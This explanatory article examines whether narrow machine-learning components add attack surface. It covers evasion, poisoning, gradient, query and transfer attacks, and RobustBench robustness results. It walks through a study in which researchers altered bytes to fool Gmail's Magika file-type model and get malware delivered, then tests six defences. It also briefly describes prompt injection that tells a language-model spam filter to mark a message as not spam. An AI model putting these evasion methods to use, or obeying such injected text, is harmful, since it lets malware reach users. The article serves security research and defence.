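# Security vulnerabilities of narrow machine learning components in larger systems

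## What does it mean to say that a narrow component adds no attack surface?

In machine learning, a program fits a model to examples, and the model then classifies or scores new inputs. Chatbots run on very large models, but many other products contain small ones that do a single job, such as scoring an email for spam, reading a road sign or recognising a file's type. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can manipulate models or extract information from them. Much of this research examines a single model in isolation, but an engineer who adds a model to a product needs to know what an attacker can now do to the product that was impossible or harder before.

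An email service might run two models on each incoming message. One gives the message a spam score. The other examines the attachment to identify its file type, because senders can rename a file or remove its extension. The service uses the file type to pick a malware scanner, because some scanners specialise in PDFs, others in Office documents or executable programs, and running all of them on every file would take too much computation. Gmail handles attachments roughly this way. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes Gmail's file-type model, whose weights take up one megabyte.

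Both models in this example are narrow components. A narrow component is a model trained for one task whose output other parts of a system use. The host system is the whole email service. The baseline system is the same service without the component, or with whatever the component replaced. For the file-type model, that would be an older tool that compares a file's bytes with hand-written signatures. Email carried malware long before email services used models, so a claim about added risk only makes sense as a comparison with the baseline.

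### Attack surface

The term "attack surface" comes from conventional software security. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced it informally for Windows, then worked with two colleagues to score seven Windows versions by counting twenty kinds of feature that attackers often used. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) defined it in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* as the set of ways in which an adversary can get into a system and possibly do damage. They meant it as a relative measure, for comparing two versions of one product or two products with similar functions. They also distinguished it from code quality, since a system with a large attack surface may contain few bugs.

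*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) formally defines a system's attack surface as three sets: the methods (pieces of code) through which data enters or leaves; the channels an attacker can connect to, such as network sockets; and the stored data items, such as files, that the attacker and the system share. One system has a larger attack surface than another if its three sets contain everything in the other's and at least one thing more. Manadhata and Wing prove that, if the two systems are otherwise alike, the potential attacks on the system with the larger surface include all those on the other and some new ones.

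A method counts as an entry point even when outside data reaches it indirectly, as when a web server's public interface passes login details to an authentication module. A file-type model deep inside a mail pipeline is also an entry point, because the code that receives mail passes it the attacker's attachment. If a team adds such a model and removes nothing, the attack surface grows by definition. So the claim that a component adds no attack surface, taken literally, is false of almost any component that handles outside data.

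The formal comparison is a limited measure of risk. In the formal model, a potential attack is any run of the system in which data goes in or out, and most such runs are harmless. Manadhata and Wing correct for this by weighing each resource's damage potential against the effort an attacker needs to use it, and they estimate a method's damage potential from the privileges it runs with. That estimate can be badly wrong for a classifier, because the damage depends on what other programs do with its output. The file-type model, for example, could run with no privileges and still send an attachment to the wrong scanner. Comparing sets also fails when a model replaces an older tool, because each version of the system contains something the other lacks, so neither attack surface counts as larger.

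### The claim in a strict and a weak form

A useful version of the claim has to be about outcomes and what they cost. In its strict form it runs: every harmful outcome that an attacker can reach with the component in place was reachable in the baseline system at no greater cost. Write c₀(o) for the least an attacker must spend to bring about a harmful outcome o in the baseline system, and c₁(o) for the least with the component in place, and let the cost be infinite where the outcome is out of reach. The strict form is then

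c₀(o) ≤ c₁(o) for every harmful outcome o.

Cost here covers money, time, expertise and the risk of getting caught. One new harm, or one lower-cost way to cause an old harm, is enough to refute the strict form. The strict form doesn't address whether the component is worth having. If a spam model stopped a million unwanted messages but opened one new vulnerability, the strict form would be false even though the service would be safer.

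The weak form of the claim is that any added risk is negligible. It can be true even if the component makes new or easier attacks possible, as long as they are so unlikely, or do so little damage, that a reasonable designer would ignore them. Establishing the weak form requires evidence about what attackers do and what a successful attack is worth to them, whereas logic alone can sometimes settle the strict form.

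Both forms are best understood as design assumptions. A team implicitly makes one of them whenever it reviews the security of the code around a model but not the model itself. General statements in the literature tend to contradict these assumptions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, hold that machine learning is open to attacks that traditional software does not face because it is statistical and based on data. Herpig, in *Attack Surface of Machine Learning*, argues that the conventional routes of attack remain much the same and that the design of machine learning adds new ones. He also points out that a generic map of these routes will not apply in full to every model. Neither statement is therefore enough to establish whether a particular component adds attack surface to a particular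 product.

The claim has to hold separately for integrity, availability and confidentiality, the three properties security engineers try to protect, because a component can leave one untouched and weaken another. An attack on integrity makes the system do the wrong thing, as when the email service delivers malware. An attack on availability keeps people from using the service, by slowing it down or getting legitimate mail rejected. An attack on confidentiality lets the attacker learn something private, such as the spam model's parameters or which emails were in its training data. (Vassilev and colleagues call confidentiality "privacy", as is usual in their field.)

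### How attackers act on a model

Evasion means deliberately changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and it keeps the property the attacker needs. For example, a spammer might reword a message until its spam score drops, while keeping a working link to the shop. Vassilev and colleagues trace demonstrations against simple spam filters back to 2004.

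Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data and so changes what the model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so an attacker who plants one through the training data must also be able to put the trigger into an input later.

How hard the attack is depends partly on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to an input will move the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and often works by sending queries and observing the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and then uses it against the real one. A company that publishes its model therefore lowers c₁ for attackers who would otherwise have lacked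 the parameters.

### Five roles, and why the role matters

Whether fooling a component changes anything depends on what the host system does with its output. Five roles cover most cases, and one component can have two at once. Gmail's file-type model, for example, replaces an older tool and also routes files.

| Role | What the host system does with the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra filter | Rejects whatever the component flags, and still runs every older check | A spam score added to a list of blocked senders |
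| Replacement | Uses the output in place of an older check's result | A file-type model instead of hand-written signatures |
| Router | Chooses which later component handles the input | A file-type label that selects a malware scanner |
| Decision-maker | Acts on the output with no further check | A network monitor that blocks an address by itself |
| Performance aid | Uses the output as a shortcut to an answer that it then verifies | A learned index, a model that guesses where a database keeps a record |

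To see the difference, let A be the set of inputs the old check accepts, B the set the new component accepts, and H the set of harmful inputs.

If the component is an extra filter, the system accepts only the inputs that pass both the old check and the new one, A ∩ B. The harmful inputs that get through are A ∩ B ∩ H, which is a subset of A ∩ H, the harmful inputs that got through before. Integrity therefore cannot worsen, even if the model decides at random or an attacker wrote it. Availability can worsen, because the service now loses every legitimate message that the old check accepts and the new filter rejects. An attacker who poisons the spam model might use this to silence a particular sender.

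The guarantee holds only if the old check keeps running as strictly as before. It no longer applies if an operator relaxes the block list because they expect the model to catch whatever gets through. Letting something through must also be the only way to damage integrity. A road-sign reader does not meet this condition, because a car can cause a crash by braking for a sign that is not there as well as by missing a real one.

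When a new model replaces an old check, the system accepts B instead of A, and any harmful inputs in B that lie outside A are new. Suppose that, of 1,000 malicious files, the old check passes 100 and the new model passes only 10, but the old check would have stopped 4 of those 10. The strict form is still false because those 4 files now get through, and an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of tool have weaknesses. Adding a space can be enough to mislead a signature-based tool, and their own published model may be misled by small, calculated changes to a file's contents, though they note that keeping the altered file usable may be hard.

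Whether a router adds attack surface depends on what it replaces. If every scanner used to run on every file, a harmful file had to get past all of them. With a router, it has to get past only the scanner that the router picks, so the set of files the system accepts can grow but cannot shrink. If the new router replaces an older, less accurate one, the set can grow or shrink. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that their model sends Office scanners several million files a day that would otherwise have gone unscanned. This is an improvement over the earlier system, but the model may still introduce new misroutings. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) records malicious attachments that reached the wrong Gmail scanner.

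When a component makes decisions, an attacker only has to fool that component. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how a system interprets a model's output, for example as a stop sign or a network attack, and then acts on it by stopping the car or filtering future traffic from an address. If no program in the baseline system blocked addresses automatically, adding such a component creates a new way for an attacker to get a victim's address blocked, by making the victim's traffic look hostile.

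A performance aid is close to the opposite case. A database with a learned index looks for a record near the position the model predicts, and widens the search if the record is not there. A wrong prediction slows the search but cannot produce a wrong answer, as long as the verification is complete. The model then does not weaken integrity, but an attacker who can cause many wrong predictions may slow the database down. Response times might also reveal something about the stored records, which would be a side channel, a kind of leak that Manadhata and colleagues explicitly exclude from their metric.

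### Where the logic meets real code

These results depend on how the code combines the outputs, which may differ from what the designer intended. Suppose an email service rejects any sender whose risk score is above 0.5. A team then adds a spam model and changes the rule to reject a message when the average of the risk and spam scores is above 0.5. The accepted set now includes messages that the old rule would have rejected, even though the team may think of the spam model as an extra filter. For example, a sender correctly given a risk score of 0.7 can now get through with a message whose spam score is 0.1, because the average is 0.4.

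*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes flaws of this general sort in deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. A team, most of them at Microsoft Research, attacked the systems with full access to their internals. The team found that vulnerabilities often lay in how program logic combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. In one pattern, a model failed to stop an invalid input, and the models after it processed data outside the range they could handle. The whole system failed if the input was adversarial, while an input that was merely odd made the later models and code behave unpredictably, which exposed information that helped an attacker look for a better input.

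Two more of their observations are relevant to the comparison with a baseline. The methods for keeping invalid inputs away from a model were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected, partly because there was less data to build them with. A standard collection for detecting faked voice recordings held 18,000 utterances, while a collection for transcription held more than 65,000. Models were also slow to repair. Later code relied on their outputs following a certain distribution, and some systems had to run old and new versions side by side until the new one had produced enough data, so known vulnerabilities remained unfixed for long periods. A hand-written rule may be quicker to patch. If so, replacing it with a model makes attacks easier over time, even if both are equally easy to fool at first.

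However, attackers in the same exercise seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters, so a system has a chance to cut them off after a few suspicious inputs. Evtimov and colleagues give no counts for these findings and do not name the product. Their account is good evidence that such flaws occur in large deployed systems, but weak evidence of how common they are.

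### Seven assumptions behind the claim

A designer who treats a narrow component as harmless is relying on some or all of the following:

1. A small, single-task model is hard to fool.
2. A component without the final say cannot matter.
3. Attackers will not bother.
4. The rest of the system will catch the component's errors.
5. The training data is trustworthy.
6. The model file and the code around it are inert, so that loading and running them does nothing except produce predictions.
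7. Harm requires a wrong classification, so that a model which gives the right answer cannot overload the system or leak data.

The assumptions support the claim in different ways. For evasion, only one of three needs to hold: the model is hard to fool, its output cannot matter, or something else catches the error. The assumption that attackers will not bother can support only the weak form of the claim, because the strict form concerns what an attacker could reach and how difficult that would be, whether or not anyone tries. The assumptions about training data, about the model file and about correct answers being harmless are all necessary, because each rules out a separate route of attack. For example, a classifier that never makes a mistake could still arrive in a file that runs an attacker's code when the service loads it.

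## Is a small, single-task model harder to fool?

Evasion requires only that a model's output depend on features the attacker can change. This is true of almost any model that reads an attacker's email, file or image, including a spam model that can do nothing except score email.

### A worked example with a linear model

A feature is a number that describes part of an input, such as how often a word occurs in an email or how bright a pixel is. A linear model, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Write x for the list of n features, w for the weights and b for a constant. The score is then

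w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Suppose the model flags an input when its score is positive, and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε in either direction. Changing feature i by δᵢ moves the score by wᵢδᵢ. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. Each feature then pulls the score down by ε|wᵢ|, and the total fall is

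ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other permitted change can do more, because no single feature can contribute more than ε|wᵢ|.

A linear model with 1,000 features and a bias term has only 1,001 parameters, but small changes to its input can still fool it. Suppose each weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.05. Changing one feature moves the score by at most 0.005, but changing all of them can move it by 5. An input that scored +3 could then score −2, and the model would no longer flag it.

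Ordinary testing on noisy inputs would probably not reveal the problem, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. If noise moved each feature up or down by 0.05, the score would typically move by about 0.005 × √1,000, or 0.16, and the model's decisions would barely change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. If there are n features and the average size of a weight is m, changing each feature by at most ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with the number of features. They tested the idea on logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability, by training it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes are visible, but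 people can still read the digits easily. On all ten digits, a shallow classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong and a neural network got 89.4% wrong, so the simpler model offered no protection.

The calculation doesn't account for limits on which features an attacker can change. A spammer, for example, has to keep a working link to the shop. Researchers call a requirement that the altered object still works a problem-space constraint. If the attacker in the worked example could change only 500 of the 1,000 features, the score would fall by 2.5 to +0.5, and the model would still flag the input. Real attackers may also have more freedom than the calculation allows, because a spammer doesn't have to keep each change small and can add fifty words to a message if they help.

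### Evasion research began with narrow models

Early research in the field mostly studied small models with one job. At a spam conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another filter. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) noted that spammers could defeat linear filters by inserting "good words", and Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how a spammer could find such changes by sending test messages.

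Non-linear models can also be fooled, although many researchers had hoped they would resist. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked support vector machines and neural networks, two common kinds. The models detected malware in PDF files and were easy to evade. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) then found that changes too small for people to see could fool deep image classifiers. Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, but Szegedy's team had also fooled shallow models, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as support for their linear account. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, later listed successful evasion of logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep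 networks.

### How an attacker finds the change

**Gradient attacks.** In a linear model, an attacker can use the signs of the weights to work out which way to move each feature. A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. The attacker can instead calculate the gradient, the slope of the model's error with respect to each feature at the current input. This normally requires the model's parameters, so it is a white-box attack.

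Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The method moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. For logistic regression, this is the most damaging change possible when no feature can move by more than ε, but for a neural network it is an approximation, because the signs of the gradient can change as the input moves.

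Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger version called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around the original input.
2. Calculate the gradient there.
3. Move every feature a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value.
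5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

The attacker's starting point matters little. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and for each image the final losses were all similar.

Gradient attacks also work on files, with some adjustments. Deleting part of a malicious PDF may break it, but adding new objects is easy, so most of these attacks only add objects. Following the gradient can also lead to strange inputs that the model still flags. Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by also steering their samples towards regions where benign files are common, a technique called mimicry. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, their attacks on neural networks had little success without mimicry and a great deal with it.

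**Query attacks.** An attacker without the parameters can sometimes work them out from the model's answers. Suppose the service returns the score of the linear model above. The attacker sends the original input, then 1,000 copies with a different feature changed in each. Each difference in score reveals one weight, so 1,001 queries are enough to calculate the best change. A model with fewer parameters takes fewer queries to copy, which helps the attacker. If the service returns only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker needs more queries.

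For more complex models, an attacker can use a genetic algorithm, which makes many variants of an input, keeps the most promising and changes them again. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes how Xu and colleagues attacked PDF malware detectors this way, both inserting and deleting objects. The attack took a lot of computation and many queries, so it may not be practical if the attacker has little time or the service would block them after a few hundred attempts.

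**Transfer attacks** suit an attacker who lacks the target model's parameters and cannot send it test queries without being noticed. The attacker collects examples of the same task, trains a substitute model on them, and runs a gradient attack on the substitute. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports reliable evasion with a substitute trained on substitute data. The attack works because models trained for the same task often learn similar weights, even if their designs differ.

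Adversarial examples usually succeed less often when transferred to a model other than the one they were built on. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to resist attack. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples built on it directly and 40.9% of those built on the other network. A narrow task probably makes a transfer attack easier to prepare, since the attacker knows exactly what the substitute model has to do, and examples of spam or common file types are easy to collect.

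### Does a larger model resist better?

The designer's assumption implies that larger models are easier to fool. RobustBench, a public benchmark that applies the same attacks to many image classifiers, is the best place to check this. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of projected gradient descent, an attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary, and the query-based Square Attack. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under all four attacks.

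A robust accuracy figure means little without its threat model, which states what the attacker can do. RobustBench's main threat model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. For ImageNet, which has larger images and many more classes, the limit is 4/255.

Without special training, size gives no protection under these conditions. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a large standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% of attacked ones. The accuracy of a standard ImageNet network falls from 76.52% to 0.00% under attack.

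*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) appears to contradict this, reporting that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for a compact model to below 15% for a very large one. However, its attacks were random changes, masks and image corruptions, chosen without searching for the model's weak points. Larger models may handle damaged images better and still be fooled by changes calculated to mislead them. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), larger networks resisted simple gradient attacks better, but only because their gradients were smaller. They were no safer against a slower attack that uses optimisation to find the change.

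Size starts to matter when a team trains a model to resist. The standard method is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as finding parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ,

where y is the correct label. The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the defender's. They found that a network needs much more capacity to solve this than to classify ordinary images. Separating the training examples is no longer enough, because the model also has to give the right answer throughout a region around each one, and this can require a far more complicated boundary between classes.

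Very simple models may be unable to represent a decision boundary that resists adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a shallow linear model cannot keep its output constant near each training example and also give different outputs for different examples. They added that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that is already too simple for its data.

The RobustBench results agree with this. In each row below, the first three models come from one paper that used the same training method for all three, so differences in their results mostly reflect the network. The last column gives the best result in the tables.

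| Dataset and limit | Small | Medium | Large | Best listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.50% (PreActResNet-18) | 63.38% (WideResNet-28-10) | 66.10% (WideResNet-70-16) | 73.71% (WideResNet-94-16) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 25.32% (ResNet-18) | 34.96% (ResNet-50) | 38.14% (WideResNet-50-2) | 59.68% (Swin-L) |

The small models here have 18 layers, and the highest CIFAR-10 figure in the tables for a network of that depth is 58.50%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust models from RobustBench and found none later than 2024, so the benchmark may lack recent defences, although *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treats it as the reference. The highest figure overall is also slightly uncertain, because Bunzel gives 75.28% for a model that Croce and colleagues list at 73.10%. RobustBench accepts results from stronger attacks than AutoAttack, which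 may explain the lower number.

Progress has been real but slow. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and an early leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, later put their method at 44.04%. The current best entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, then fitted a formula for the loss:

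L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are estimated constants, of which B and E depend on image quality. A larger model shrinks only the first term. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% no matter how much computing power a team uses. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some no longer looked like their original class.

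A small model can make up some of the difference in robustness with more or better data. Bartoldson and colleagues beat an earlier record by about one percentage point with a model a third of the size, using the same amount of training compute. Another approach is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large robust one. *DARD* (2025) reports that this gave 18-layer networks better robust accuracy than earlier networks of the same design. *ProARD* (2025) also proposes distillation for small networks, on the grounds that their limited capacity makes ordinary adversarial training less effective.

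The evidence therefore suggests that small models tend to be easier to fool than large ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the designer assumed. But replacing a small component with a large one wouldn't necessarily make a product safe. Even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of the images under attack, and an attacker who can choose among many inputs may need only one that works.

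Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with standard models of the same or a similar design, and the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. About half of all his comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the gap was 7.9 points when he kept only exact matches. A loss of that size in a spam model could send much more legitimate mail to the junk folder, which may be worse for the service than the attacks.

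These benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to the components in most products. They measure robustness to tiny changes in every part of a picture, but someone attacking a mail filter is more likely to make large changes to a few parts of a message. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. A model with 59.53% robust accuracy classified 31.1% of them correctly, while the standard model, which had no resistance to AutoAttack, classified 74.4% correctly.

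### Where narrowness does help

The best argument for narrow models is that an attacker may control only a few of their inputs. In the linear calculation, how far an attacker can move the score depends on how many features they control and how much they can change each one. Suppose a model scores logins from twelve numbers, and an attacker can affect only three of them. If each of the three runs from 0 to 1 and their weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker can't move the score by more than 0.9. Any login that would otherwise score more than 0.9 above the flagging threshold stays flagged.

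This is a small proof of robustness. It covers every attack through those three features, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Similarly, a model that reads twenty yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, so a team could check its answer to every one. Proofs for neural networks are harder, but some designs make them possible if the model can be less accurate or less flexible. A proof of this kind shows only that the output stays the same within the stated limits, so a model that was wrong about the original input will stay wrong within them.

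A model with few parameters can still accept a wide range of inputs. The Gmail file-type model is tiny, but the sender chooses the contents it processes, and researchers have evaded it. A road-sign recognition model may be just as small and still take thousands of pixels as input. Designers cannot infer from the size of components like these how well they resist attack, and have to test them against someone trying to fool them.

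Narrow outputs also limit what an attacker can do. A file-type model can only pick a label from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot make it produce an arbitrary command or a persuasive lie. The host system can sometimes check the label as well, for example by testing whether a file labelled as a PDF opens as one. Except where the model's only job is to save time, as with a learned index, such checks are usually partial, because a quick check that was always right would make the model unnecessary. An attacker may be able to get past both the model and a partial check, for example with a file that opens correctly as a PDF but contains malware.

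The clearest advantage of a narrow model is that it doesn't follow instructions. If an email service uses a general-purpose language model to detect spam, a spammer can hide a sentence in a message that tells the model to label it as not spam, and the model may comply. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives both its instructions and the message as text, and may not distinguish between them. Using a general model for only one task doesn't remove the problem, because the model can still follow other instructions. A small classifier trained only to score spam cannot follow the hidden sentence. It scores the sentence as part of the message, so the spammer must instead find words that lower the score.

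## Can a component matter if it only sorts inputs for others?

Fooling a model that only sorts inputs can help an attacker even when another program makes the final decision. Gmail uses the label from its file-type model, Magika, to help choose which malware scanner will examine an attachment and to enforce rules about file types, such as a ban on executable attachments. Magika doesn't judge whether the attachment is malicious. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and nine colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind published *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, in which they got a malicious file through Gmail by fooling Magika along with some older checks. Seven of the ten had also co-written the paper that introduced Magika.

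### How a wrong label defeats a good scanner

Gmail checks attachments in three stages to save computation. A fast scan first looks for signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. If it finds none, the second stage identifies the file's type and sends the file to one or more specialised scanners. In the third stage, each scanner looks for one type of subtler malware, such as malicious PDFs or JavaScript.

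Magika works in the second stage, alongside older type detectors based on hand-written rules. It reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file, which keeps it fast but leaves most of a large file unread. The version that Nasr's team attacked chose among 113 types. Fratantonio and colleagues gave each type its own confidence threshold, and if no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label for unknown or plain-text files.

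Suppose a PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch 5% of them. If the router labels 99% of PDFs correctly, the system catches 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 of the malicious ones, or about 98%. If attackers can get 90% of their PDFs mislabelled, the system catches only 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.05, or about 14%. Detection falls because the router now sends only 10% of malicious PDFs to the PDF scanner, which still catches 99% of those it receives.

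Jana and Shmatikov (2012) explain in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* why the wrong scanner so often misses the malware. To save time, scanners usually apply only the signatures and analyses that suit a file's type. Many types also need unpacking before their contents are visible. In one test, the open-source scanner ClamAV mistook an archive for a settings file. It didn't unpack the archive, and it looked for a test virus only at the start of the file, so it missed the copy inside. A scanner may still catch mislabeled malware by searching the raw bytes, or because the signatures for the wrong type happen to include it.

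### Changing the label

Google had published Magika's parameters before the study began. Nasr's team guessed that Gmail used the same ones, and confirmed it by sending a few files through Gmail and getting similar results. This gave them a white-box attack on a production system, which is unusual.

A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can't change it by a tiny fraction as they could a pixel's brightness. The attack adapts a method that other researchers developed to find text that makes language models misbehave. It uses the gradient to shortlist the bytes that affect the label most, tries replacement values, keeps the best change and repeats.

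The first experiment used 1,130 files, ten of each type, and did not require the altered files to still work. Changing fewer than three bytes caused over half of the binary files to be misclassified, and changing five did the same for about 90% of all files. Five bytes make up 0.3% of what Magika reads, even when the file is several megabytes long.

These files came from Magika's test set. When Fratantonio and colleagues built that set, they left out any file from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, if one of those programs flagged it. The files were therefore probably harmless. The experiment measured how easily an attacker can change a label, not how often malware would get past a scanner as a result.

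In the second experiment, the altered file had to remain valid, which is a problem-space constraint. The victim's operating system still had to recognise the file's type, and the program that opens it still had to read it. Most formats leave room for harmless changes, such as in comments or descriptive fields that programs ignore. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats can hold more than 1,000 of these ignored bytes near the start of the file, where Magika looks.

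The researchers tested the attack on seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF (the Linux program format). The attack succeeded 90% of the time when it could change at most 13 bytes, and every time when there was no limit. Office files needed the most changes. The files in the Gmail demonstration were the only ones the researchers confirmed still worked as malware. For the other formats, they relied on each format's rules to conclude that the malware would still work.

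The number of changed bytes is a crude measure of how hard an attack is. A person may notice if an image looks strange, but people rarely inspect the comments inside a PDF. An attacker who can change 1,000 bytes has little reason to change only 13. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare defences.

### One PDF through Gmail

An attack that makes the model mislabel a file succeeds at the component level. Attackers want system-level success, in which the whole product does what they want. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers tested for this by sending malware through Gmail to a second account that they controlled.

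The attack also had to get past Gmail's other checks. Gmail rejected any upload with a name ending in .exe and seemed to send files with names ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification, so the team removed the file's extension. To pass the signature scan, they chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had missed. They altered it to fool both Magika and the rule-based type detectors, and Gmail delivered it.

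This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The demonstration used one file, and Nasr and colleagues report no success rate for the full pipeline. They also report no trial with a copy that fooled the older detectors but not Magika, so it is hard to know how much of the success came from fooling the model. The file had already evaded popular antivirus programs, so its delivery is weaker evidence of misrouting than the delivery of a file that Gmail's PDF scanner was known to catch.

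Removing the extension also creates a problem for the attacker, because the victim's computer may not know how to open the file. The team's PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add the extension back.

Researchers disagree about how much a type detector should rely on extensions. Lagadec (2025), in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, points out that operating systems mostly use the extension to decide which program opens a file. He demonstrated this with a file that opened as a web page, a PDF or a script depending only on its name, so its contents alone don't determine a correct label. He recommends starting from the extension and then checking that the contents match. But the scanners that Jana and Shmatikov tested all ignored extensions, because a user can choose to open a file with any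 program. Gmail appears to use both the extension and the contents, which made the attack harder.

### Six ways to defend the router

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence. They wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the pipeline.

In every case, Gmail would run a private model while the public one stayed available. The attacker would know the defence but not its random choices or secret key. They could collect similar files and train substitute models, so the main threat would be a transfer attack.

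The easiest defence is to retrain the model from a different random starting point. With ten changed bytes, adversarial examples built on one such model fooled another only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target's own parameters. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. Even one extra substitute helped noticeably, and with many, the attack worked almost as well as one using the target's parameters.

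Giving the private model a different architecture reduced transfer further. When the attacker responded by training substitutes with a variety of architectures, the attack again became more successful, but this did not guarantee success.

The team also tried shifting the three segments of the file that the private model reads by up to a few hundred bytes and keeping their positions secret. This hindered an attacker with one substitute model, but an attacker who trained thousands of them, each reading slightly different positions, succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could train fewer models by sending test files and using the answers to narrow down the positions.

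Adversarial training had a different weakness. The team trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes, and each model resisted attacks within its own limit, but nearly every attack that changed more bytes succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% without this training to 97% with a 10-byte limit and below 90% with a 15-byte limit. Google runs Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week. If the test files are representative, a loss of two percentage points would mean about two billion more wrong labels for every hundred billion files.

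A fifth method alters the public model instead. Transfer attacks work well when two models have similar gradients, because a change that misleads one then tends to mislead the other. The team took a trained model and trained it further to minimise

L = L_class + λC,

where L_class measures its classification errors, C measures how similar its gradients are to the private model's, and λ sets how much similarity counts. The result is a public model that labels files about as well as before but is a poor guide to attacking the private one. Unfortunately, an attacker can apply the same method to train more substitutes, and this sharply reduced the number of bytes they had to change.

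The sixth defence, which Google deployed in Gmail, scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that repeats substitution and mixing steps over several rounds. Full encryption would hide the patterns the model needs to recognise, so the team applied only one round, to 16 bytes at a time, and trained the model on the scrambled bytes. One round took less than a microsecond per file and had little effect on accuracy, though more rounds reduced it sharply.

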